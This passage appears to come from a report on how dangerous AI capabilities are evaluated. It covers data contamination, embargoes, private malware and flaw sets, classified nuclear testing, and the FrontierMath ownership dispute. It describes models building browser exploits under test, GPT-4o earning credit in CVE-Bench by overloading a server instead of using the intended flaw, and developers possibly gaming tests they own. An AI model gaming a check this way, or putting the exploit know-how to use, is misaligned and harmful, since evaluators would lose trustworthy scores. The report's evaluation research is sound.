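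*New Scientist* later pointed out that the group had published a key part of the answer in 2023. These pieces of DNA travel in particles that use tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and the 2023 paper, which the system had been given, described how they take the tails. The group had not published its finding that the DNA could pick up tails from outside the cell, including from viruses that infect other species. Penadés replied that everything needed had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

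The reply is reasonable, and it limits what the case can prove. The system could not have recalled the final answer, since nobody had published it, but it had much less left to work out than the group's years of work suggest. Anthropic's human testers found a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an idea they considered new. Both abilities matter for misuse, because recombination may be enough to help someone reproduce a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

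Judging a match is no longer difficult if anyone with the records can check the answer to each question. The 99 questions in BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic lists among its life-sciences benchmarks rather than its weapons evaluations, are based on objectively checkable properties of real data. For a question of this type, an evaluator might give a model the gene activity in a tissue sample and ask whether the donor was male or female. A grader can then check the answer against the laboratory's records, without having to decide whether a clever interpretation deserves credit.

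The Dyno tests also have the advantage of checkable answers, but they require a graded prediction over many sequences, a task on which even specialists make errors. Checkable answers do not prevent contamination if the data behind them are public.

### How long to keep the data secret

To prevent training contamination, an embargo has to outlast the training cutoff of every model the evaluator plans to test with the data. Mythos 5.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026. Results published that July would have come too late for its main training data, but a successor could have trained on them.

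Unlike CASP, which uses new proteins in every round, Dyno has used the same RNA task since 2018. Anthropic uses the task to compare successive models, so publishing the data would spoil both future tests and the comparison. A company can have commercial reasons to keep data private for that long. University scientists usually need to publish, and a delay of several years could keep a doctoral student from getting a job. Evaluators who want long embargoes may therefore depend on companies for their data and be limited to the kinds of experiment that companies find worth doing.

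### Whether related data are public

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Dyno tests are free of contamination from training data, because the sequences and objectives are unpublished. This is a good reason to think no model has memorised the answers, but a model could still benefit from the many related sequences in public databases.

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Tu then repeated the test with the amino acids in each protein shuffled. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, did about 15 percentage points better on the real proteins. The GPT and Gemini models did almost no better on the real proteins than on the shuffled ones. The recent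 Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as we would expect if they had learned from sequence databases.

This affects how to read the capsid test. Anthropic's main condition is meant to show whether "domain knowledge alone" can beat a protein language model. If Mythos 5.1 learned from large numbers of protein sequences, it is partly a protein language model itself, and its score may depend less on biological reasoning than the condition's name ("reasoning only") implies. Tu tested proteins, so the finding does not directly apply to the RNA task.

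Such training does not invalidate the score. The latest Claude models could still predict 56 proteins that Tu and a colleague also tried, which became public only in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative. Ouyang was more sceptical in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, after testing whether Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's shape as a human expert would. The important question for a risk assessment is how far the learned patterns carry over to unfamiliar sequences, because a model that depends on known relatives may be much less useful for designing a protein with none.

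Evaluators could examine this by reporting scores separately for sequences with and without close public relatives. The capsid test's five conditions partly address this, since they show how much each collection of public data helps when the model receives it during the test, but not how much the model had already learned in training.

### Whether a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one

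Anthropic justifies the RNA task by arguing that designing biological sequences is an early step in many routes to harm, so getting better at it raises the risk in all of them. The same skill is useful in medicine. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes the company saying that the capsid work shows promise for gene therapy but "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses".

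A harmless task has large practical advantages. Dyno can give it to job candidates, which no responsible company could do with a weapons task. Models are also unlikely to refuse it. Models were prone to refuse Anthropic's tests on known biological weapons, so the company took several of those scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the safety training, but it ran both Dyno tests on the final model.

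The weakness of this approach is that the dangerous version of the task may be much harder. Dyno's participants get measured examples and have to improve one number. Someone trying to design a harmful agent might have few relevant measurements and need several, possibly conflicting, properties at once. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". As with written questions, a low score would therefore be more informative than a high one, but it would be reassuring only about a model working alone, because specialised design software might supply the skill the model lacked.

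Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on the RNA test and the only mark on the capsid test, but Anthropic still judged it to be below CB-2. The company based this judgment on weaknesses that neither test measures, including poor strategic judgment and misreadings of the scientific literature that only a specialist would catch. It also judged two later models to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results in biology and chemistry as only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran exercises in which teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, but they found the model poor at judging which ideas were new.

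Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The complaint also applies to the Dyno tests. Anthropic has defined a notable score for each test but has not said what score, if any, would change its judgment about CB-2.

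## Using private malware collections, undisclosed flaws and private code

Dyno can keep its RNA data private for years because the secrecy harms nobody. But if an evaluator keeps a web browser flaw secret, everyone who uses that browser stays exposed until its makers repair it, and the repair reveals the flaw to everyone else. An undisclosed flaw is therefore an excellent test question for only a limited time.

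Evaluators of hacking skill can also use collections of malware (malicious software) or write their own tasks in private. They have good reason to, because the public material that most hacking tests use is becoming less useful.

### Why public contests and catalogued flaws age badly

Many tests come from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a specially prepared program to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Competitors often post write-ups of their solutions, which help students but also give models worked answers to the tests. Cybench consists of 40 such challenges, and models have looked up some of the answers online. It is also now too easy. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges ten times each on Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in every attempt. By June 2026 Anthropic had stopped running Cybench, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists it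 as a historical benchmark.

Some models can answer many old security contest questions without seeing the evidence. Boss of the SOC is a public contest from the software company Splunk, in which players search a company's logs to reconstruct an attack. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave several models the 31 scored questions from its first edition without the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50%. Claude Fable 5 earned 15% this way but 88% with the logs, so a high score on the contest doesn't require prior knowledge of the answers. Kassianik and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with contamination, though not proof of it. Some models may be more willing to guess. They recommend that evaluators add private questions or fresh incidents before treating such scores as a measure of skill.

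Catalogued flaws have a similar problem. Each is numbered in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and once the maintainers of an open-source program release a patch, anyone can compare the code before and after. A model with internet access can do the same. CAISI warns that such solution contamination can occur even when the test is newer than the model.

One way around this is to include the patch in the task. In ExploitBench, which Anthropic and CAISI both use, the model receives a vulnerable version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, then has to build an exploit, which is a working attack on the flaw. Knowing the patch beforehand therefore can't invalidate the test, although knowing a published exploit still could.

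Public tests may not stay useful for long, even if nobody leaks the answers. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells attack testing, so Slater has an interest in making this claim, but the Cybench results show a similar pattern.

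### Malware collections

Antivirus companies see many malicious files before anyone has described them. Microsoft used such files to test Project Ire, an AI agent it announced in 2025. The agent decides whether a program is malicious without any information about where the program came from. It uses decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something like source code, and other analysis tools. It records the evidence for each claim and then gives a verdict.

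According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the first test used public Windows drivers, the small programs that let Windows work with hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database and the harmless ones from Windows Update. Project Ire flagged 83% of the malicious files (its recall), and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious (its precision).

The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts to review. All were newer than the training cutoff of the language models inside Project Ire. Precision was 0.89 but recall was 0.26, and the agent wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

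The second set left out familiar files, but it was also much harder by design, since it contained only files that Microsoft's other tools had failed on. Microsoft reports no test on older files of the same difficulty, so the novelty of the files could account for most of the fall in recall or very little of it.

The precision also depends on how many of the files were malicious, which Microsoft does not report but which follows from the other figures. Call the malicious share m. Project Ire correctly flagged 0.26m of all the files. At a precision of 0.89, its false alarms came to 0.26m × (0.11 ÷ 0.89), or about 0.032m. They also came to 4% of the harmless files:

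0.032m = 0.04 × (1 − m), so m ≈ 0.55

About 2,200 of the 4,000 files were malicious. Project Ire found roughly 580 of them and raised about 70 false alarms, a precision of 89%. That is good for a queue of suspicious files, but precision would be lower on an ordinary computer, where far fewer files are malicious. If only 1% of the files had been malicious, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 6%.

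The ground truth in the second test depends on expert judgment, as it does in TroubleshootingBench. Microsoft says no automatic check can confirm whether a file is malicious, because legitimate software shares many behaviours with malware. For example, honest companies also protect their programs against reverse engineering.

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) used public malware samples for CyberSOCEval, a test from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, although CrowdStrike announced it as built on the company's "frontline threat intelligence". The researchers ran the samples in CrowdStrike's sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and based 609 questions on the records. A Llama model from Meta drafted the questions and answers, and security experts checked and edited every one.

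Each question has up to ten options, and a model scores only if it selects all the correct options and no others. Random guessing would score about 0.6%, while the models of 2025 scored between 23% and 34%. A test built from public samples can therefore still be hard, because a model that has seen a malicious file, or an article about it, may not know what a particular sandbox recorded. That protection is weaker now because Deason and colleagues released the questions as open source to encourage developers to improve on them.

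Both projects measure defensive analysis. A model that scores well can help an analyst recognise malware, but the results don't show whether it could write any. CrowdStrike also keeps private evaluations, including some on malware analysis. Its *Benchmaxxing* (2026) describes changing the test sets regularly and separating the people who write the tests from those who build the systems. Those tests are also defensive, and CrowdStrike, which sells security products, gives no scores from them.

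There appears to be little public evidence of offensive tests built from private malware. None of the cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card or CAISI's July assessment uses malware samples. One likely reason is that the evaluator would have to ask a model for working malware and then run the result to see whether it worked, whereas a test of exploits can stop once the model has read a harmless secret file.

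A company like Microsoft, whose Defender software scans more than a billion devices a month, can easily replace its samples. Labelling them is expensive because experts have to analyse the difficult files by hand. The labels also can't stay secret for long, because Microsoft has to block files it knows are malicious to protect its customers, and blocking a file reveals its label. Project Ire itself produced the evidence for blocking one sample from a sophisticated hacking group, which Defender now blocks. Files from customers' machines may also contain private information, which makes them hard to share with outside evaluators.

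### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

Tests that use flaws are easier to score than tests that use suspicious files, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. The best-documented test of this kind began as a search for flaws in the Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Anthropic's researchers also asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

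The Firefox flaws were undisclosed when Opus 4.6 first worked on them. After Mozilla patched them in Firefox 148, Anthropic turned the task into a permanent evaluation using the older Firefox 147.

The model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had caused in Firefox 147, with the inputs that triggered them. It works on Firefox's JavaScript engine in an isolated container, without the additional defences that protect a real browser. To get full marks, it has to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. It gets half marks for partial control of the program. The model makes five attempts starting from each category, for a total of 250. It also has to decide which crashes are worth pursuing, because many don't lead to an exploit.

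Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, produced a working exploit in 245 of the 250 attempts (98%). Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 and Opus 5 in 131. The test was close to saturation about half a year after Opus 4.6 had almost always failed it.

Anthropic found that almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from, so these 250 attempts do not amount to 250 different problems. A score of 98% could therefore mean that a model can exploit two flaws very reliably. This also makes the test fragile, because a public explanation of either flaw would show how to solve most of it.

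### How the clock runs out

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on 1 March and reports it privately to the maintainers. They release a patch on 1 May, and the researcher publishes a detailed explanation on 15 May. A model with a training cutoff in April cannot have learned about the flaw from the patch or the explanation, so an evaluator can use the flaw to test that model even years later, as long as the model has no internet access. A model with a June cutoff may have trained on both.

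The shelf life therefore depends on which model the evaluator is testing, and this makes progress hard to measure. If the evaluator compares the April model with the June one, only the June model could have seen the published explanation. Any gain might reflect greater skill, exposure to the explanation, or both.

Like the June model, Mythos 5.1 may have seen material about the flaws in training, because Mozilla patched them before the model's cutoff. Ben Asher and colleagues had also published a detailed account of how Opus 4.6 exploited one of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether that flaw is one of the two behind most of the successes, and its account of the Firefox results includes no check for contamination. This material could partly explain the 24 extra exploits that Mythos 5.1 produced over Mythos 5, though Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on other exploit tests.

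An evaluator could try to keep the flaw secret by never reporting it, but that would leave the browser's users exposed for the sake of a more reliable score. Someone else might also find the flaw or steal the evaluator's notes. No published evaluation described here relies on withholding a flaw. Anthropic says it looked for flaws in other companies' software under authorised disclosure programmes or arrangements.

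A test built on an undisclosed flaw can still measure danger after the flaw becomes public. Anthropic notes that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that owners have patched on only some devices. A model that can read about such a flaw and quickly turn it into an attack would be useful to a criminal, whether or not it had seen the flaw in training. Under Anthropic's framework, a model reaches the lower cyber risk tier if it gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, and the higher tier if it can run whole operations alone and develop new offensive methods. Old flaws are therefore reasonable material for testing the first ability but poor evidence of the second.

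### Letting the model find new flaws

Evaluators can do without an answer key by asking the model to find flaws that nobody knows about. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview this way. If a model finds such a flaw and demonstrates a working exploit, training contamination is very unlikely to explain the result, at least for that flaw.

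Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so a model that finds 20 may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Models are also awkward to compare, because the maintainers repair the flaws the first model finds and the second then has to search different software. The evaluator could give the second model the old version, but the repairs are public by then and could reveal the flaws.

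Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, named after a Google project that searches open-source software for crashes, is a more standardised version of the search. The model receives a fully patched program and a starting point, but no clues about where a flaw might be. The September version had about 830 starting points from 228 projects. Anthropic selected starting points with inputs known to cause a crash, so others may already have known about a flaw that was new to the model. Scores run from 0.2 for causing a memory error to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

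| Model | Found a flaw (share of attempts) | Reached the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

On OSS-Fuzz, the three models found flaws about equally often but differed in what they could do with them. Even the best model reached the top score on only about 2% of the starting points, compared with 98% on Firefox. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the Firefox test supplies the crashes, but OSS-Fuzz leaves much more room to measure improvement.

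Finding a new flaw used to take weeks of a specialist's time or a lucky discovery, but models have made it easier. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, as saying that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An evaluator could build several tests from that many flaws, but releasing the fixes limited how long any of the flaws would stay private.

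Using a model to find new material for a test also limits the test to flaws that the model can find. The Firefox evaluation contains only crashes that Opus 4.6 found. It therefore omits flaws that no current model can find, which may be the ones that would best distinguish future models.

### Privately written tasks and private code

An evaluator who plants a flaw in a program written for the test doesn't need to notify anyone, because nobody else uses the program. The evaluator can keep using the task privately until someone leaks it or models become too good at it.

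CVE-Bench is a public test in which a model attacks a server running software with a catalogued flaw. To pass, the model must cause a particular effect, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. CAISI has used its own version, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. It has not said how many private tasks it added or where they came from. If they also use catalogued flaws, their source material is public.

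Keeping test material private did not prevent scoring errors. When CAISI searched its logs for 15 tasks, it found that several models had caused the required effect without using the intended flaw. In one case, GPT-4o got credit for exploiting a subtle flaw when it had simply overloaded the server until it stopped responding. The developers of the public CVE-Bench had meanwhile released an update that closed some of these loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it.

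Publishing a test lets outsiders find this kind of error. Microsoft's security researchers discovered a bug in CyberSOCEval's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the scores. When a test is private, only its owner can look for errors, so a mistake can go unnoticed for as long as the owner trusts the results. Some owners do check. Anthropic found that its own grading of Cybench had marked some correct answers wrong.

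CAISI used its additions to CVE-Bench only briefly. By July 2026, it had moved CVE-Bench to its list of historical benchmarks and was running public cyber capability tests instead, including ExploitBench. CAISI apparently found a new, difficult public test more useful than an older, partly private one.

The security company Irregular, which has tested models for OpenAI, writes its own suite of challenges covering attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection. There should therefore be no old write-ups for a model to find, but readers have to trust the company's account of how hard and realistic the challenges are.

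Simulated networks take the most work to build. "The Last Ones", which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI have used together, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Experts built into it a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts.

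The step count gives a more detailed result than pass or fail, but the attack path was deliberately built into the test network. A real network may have no such path, or may have defenders who notice the intruder. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that their network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access. The test is also becoming less able to distinguish between the strongest models, as four others had already completed it, the best of them in seven out of ten attempts.

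Using real private code would make an evaluation more realistic. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in closed-source software. A model is unlikely to have trained on such code, but the evaluator needs the owner's permission to attack it. If the evaluation finds a flaw in a product that people use, the evaluator again has a duty to report it and faces a disclosure deadline.

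### How much is already familiar

The choice of material involves different compromises:

| | Malware collections | Undisclosed flaws | Privately written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Expert verdict | Working exploit | Solution planted by the writer |
| Shelf life | Until someone describes the file | Until a patch or explanation enters training data | Until a leak or saturation |
| Cost of renewal | Low for files, high for labels | Falling as models find more flaws | High, since experts build each task |
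| Main duties | Contain the file and protect customers | Report the flaw and allow time for a repair | Few for invented code; permission for borrowed code |
| Likely public relatives | Earlier versions of the same malware | Flaws of the same type | Common weaknesses and old contest puzzles |

The last row matters most for contamination, as it does with proteins and laboratory protocols. Malware authors reuse code, and security companies group programs that share it into families. One of the five categories in CyberSOCEval consists of a single family, the remote-access program Remcos. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 new malicious files, of which 900 belong to a family that researchers have described for years. A model that recognises 95% of the old family and 20% of the rest would score 87.5%, although it misses most of the really new files.

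Project Ire's difficult files probably included fewer obvious relatives of known malware, since Microsoft's other tools would have caught many of those. But Microsoft doesn't report how many of the files belonged to known families. Simulated networks have a similar problem. The private networks that outside testers used to test Mythos Preview were new to the model, but they contained familiar weaknesses that any security textbook covers: outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords.

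As with altered protocols, that familiarity is partly realistic, but it makes the score misleading as evidence that a model can do something new. Separate scores would help here too, if the evaluator sets aside whole malware families or types of flaw rather than individual files.

For the second version of its Firefox test, Anthropic similarly removed the crashes from the two flaws that Mythos Preview had relied on. Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Across both versions, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without those crashes. Based on a few of its records, Anthropic suspects that it had identified the two flaws as the most promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those crashes were removed.

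## Deciding who may see the material

The owner of a private test gives up the kind of outside help that caught the bug in CyberSOCEval. Each extra reader might leak the test but might also notice a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or an undeclared interest in the result.

Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of leaking a test and a 30% chance of noticing a particular wrong answer. With three readers, the chance of a leak within a year is 3%, and the chance that someone notices the error is 66%. With ten readers, the figures are 10% and 97%. With fifty, someone will almost certainly notice the error, but the chance of a leak is 39%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few readers, while the risk keeps growing. These figures hold only if readers act independently. Ten employees of one company may share the same training, the same blind spots and the same interest in the score,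 so the choice of readers matters as well as the number.

Evaluators use five arrangements, listed here from the most closed to the most open:

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions and catch errors | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test run by a government | Officials and contractors with security clearance | One agency may both set and apply the threshold |
| Set held by an independent evaluator | Its staff and hired experts, sometimes a developer | The evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to test early |
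| Set held by the developer | The developer's staff and hired experts | The developer gains from a convenient score |
| Public part, private remainder | Anyone for the public part, few people for the rest | Depends on who holds the remainder |
| Full release | Anyone | Outsiders can check the questions, though not how a developer used them |

### The nuclear partnership

A company cannot easily find out whether its model knows something secret about nuclear weapons, because the people who could check the model's answers may not share the correct ones. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to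 get dangerous information out of it. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to end in February 2025. Anthropic believed that no leading model had been used in a top secret environment before.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the pilot. Outsiders don't know what the experts asked, how often Claude gave a correct and dangerous answer, or whether the newer model gave more such answers. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether the experts worked from classified records or from their own knowledge. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because if NNSA announced which of Claude's answers were right, it would confirm them for anyone who could get the same answers from the model.

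NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts and a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless, as its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes. It announced the classifier in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then confirmed that the classifier's labels matched the expected ones.

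The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the worrying ones and raising no false alarms. These scores measure how well the classifier works, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons, so they can't serve as the result of a dangerous capability evaluation.

They are also less precise than they look. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so if c is the share of prompts that were worrying:

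0.052c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

A set of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms in 80 attempts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% (at 95% confidence), which would matter for a filter that checks real conversations. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news.

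Classified records are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But a model that only recalls an answer can still be dangerous, as with old software flaws. For example, it might repeat a secret from a leaked document.

None of the evaluations described here draws on sealed historical archives, such as the closed files of an old weapons programme. Such files could record what people tried and why it failed, giving an evaluator ground truth without a new experiment. Where the law sets an opening date, the evaluator would also know in advance when the material might start to reach training data. But the files most useful for a test might also be the most useful to someone repeating the work, so governments would have reason to keep them closed for longer.

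### Classified testing in 2026

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agreements support testing in classified environments. It reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement does not give the number of classified evaluations.

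Staff from other agencies may take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. Its members have included experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The people who see a classified test can therefore have quite different expertise, though they all work for the same government.

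Microsoft made a parallel agreement with UK AISI. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* mentions it but does not say that it covers classified work.

A month after the CAISI agreements, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells them to set a score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers who volunteer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme as a licensing requirement, and it allows agencies to share assessments with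 developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

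An agency could keep the test questions secret and still publish who sets the threshold, who reviews it and which companies take part. These details wouldn't help anyone pass the test or attack a computer. It is harder to decide whether to publish the level of the threshold, because an adversary could learn from it what the government considers dangerous.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their staff already do secure work for the defence department, and the centres don't depend on money from AI developers, though they do depend on government funding. Adding them would take more time and money,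 but it would let people whose interests differ from the NSA's see the questions while the questions stayed classified.

If an undetected error makes the benchmark overrate a model, the developer may give the government early access for no good reason. If the error makes it underrate a model, the people who defend hospitals and banks could lose their chance to prepare before release.

The government can also keep test data private without classifying it. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

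### SecureBio's question sets

SecureBio keeps its virology and biology questions private and runs them itself on unreleased models. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It published a summary and a longer report with the scores.

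This gives readers a second opinion from people who don't sell the model. But SecureBio can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, so an evaluator in its position has a reason to avoid offending the company. Some developers now have outside assessors work inside the company, which gives the assessors better access, but they still depend on the developer's agreement.

The questions are also less closely held than this arrangement suggests, because OpenAI has a copy of the virology test. SecureBio does not say in its summary of its GPT-5.6 tests who else may obtain its question sets or on what terms, so outsiders can't know how many copies exist. Even when SecureBio runs the test, a developer that hosts the model could in principle record the questions, unless the two sides use technical means to hide them.

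### How ABC-Bench limits information hazards

SecureBio staff also led the development of ABC-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out biological work with software tools. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, set out seven design principles for benchmarks of this kind. A benchmark should:

- measure skills that could help someone cause serious harm, while minimising information hazards
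- test models as agents with tools
- sample a diverse range of skills
- cover the steps of a path to harm, so that the results can be combined
- use objective, reproducible scoring, preferably by a program
- allow many models to be tested quickly
- include a precisely specified human baseline

To meet the first principle's requirement on information hazards, Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the most sensitive of their three tasks, chose skills that the public literature already documented, and tried to measure ability without adding to it. They acknowledge an "attention hazard", the risk that publishing an evaluation draws attention to a dangerous possibility, but judged the benefits of systematic safety testing to be greater.

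Liu and colleagues' claim about public documentation is weaker for the most sensitive task. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that this task has no published protocol, and they use this to explain why models did worst on it. The task may combine only public techniques, but the combination itself is not public, so withholding the prompt is the more important protection.

Some of the principles help keep the material secret. If a program does the scoring, no human marker has to read a model's hazardous answers. A human baseline makes secrecy harder, because people have to attempt the task. Liu and colleagues report results from 13 experts on the most sensitive task, so at least 13 people outside the core team probably saw it. The researchers paid each expert $200 per task and used screenshots to check that nobody had help from an AI. Evaluators who want a larger and more reliable baseline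 have to show the task to more people.

Reproducible scoring also has less value when the prompt is secret, because a company with access can repeat the test and get comparable results but an outside scientist can't. That scientist can still check the description of the method and the number of experts. Liu and colleagues are also candid about the weaknesses of their baseline. For example, they think some experts scored poorly because the test made them write code for jobs they would normally do with a dedicated design tool.

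### The FrontierMath dispute

The maker of a benchmark may not own it. A dispute in January 2025 over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, showed why ownership matters, though the problems themselves pose no danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had announced the benchmark in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Many readers assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

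On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, far above earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and critics soon pointed out that many contributors had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. But the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

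Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise, but a company can benefit from having a test without training on it. If it tries several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best, the final score will tend to overstate the model's ability. OpenAI could compare versions this way at any time, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch AI to run the test.

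Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on a held-out set. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems for that test, and OpenAI would not receive the solutions.

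OpenAI would still own these 50 problems and see the questions. It could pay mathematicians to solve them, though that would take deliberate effort and leave a trail of people who knew. The set would also detect only large effects. If a model scored about 25% on both the 50 held-out problems and the other 250, the margin of error on the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.13

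Prior access could inflate a score by ten percentage points and the comparison might well miss it, even if the two groups were equally difficult.

The label "Private" also caused confusion. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, pointed out that results on the set kept from OpenAI did not seem to be public. Its author had first mistaken another set for this one because the other set had "Private" in its name. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the label covered the 290 of the original 300 problems that the public could not see. OpenAI could have most of the answers to those problems.

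A developer wants a high score in mathematics but may prefer a low one on a danger test, because a high score in virology may require it to add safeguards or delay a release. If it owns the test, it can benefit from using a strict marking key or making only a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI partly guards against this by reporting scores that count refusals as successes. Owning the test does let a developer run it on every version of a model without sending hazardous questions outside the company. However, the people best placed to find an error that lowers the score all work for the company that the error would benefit.

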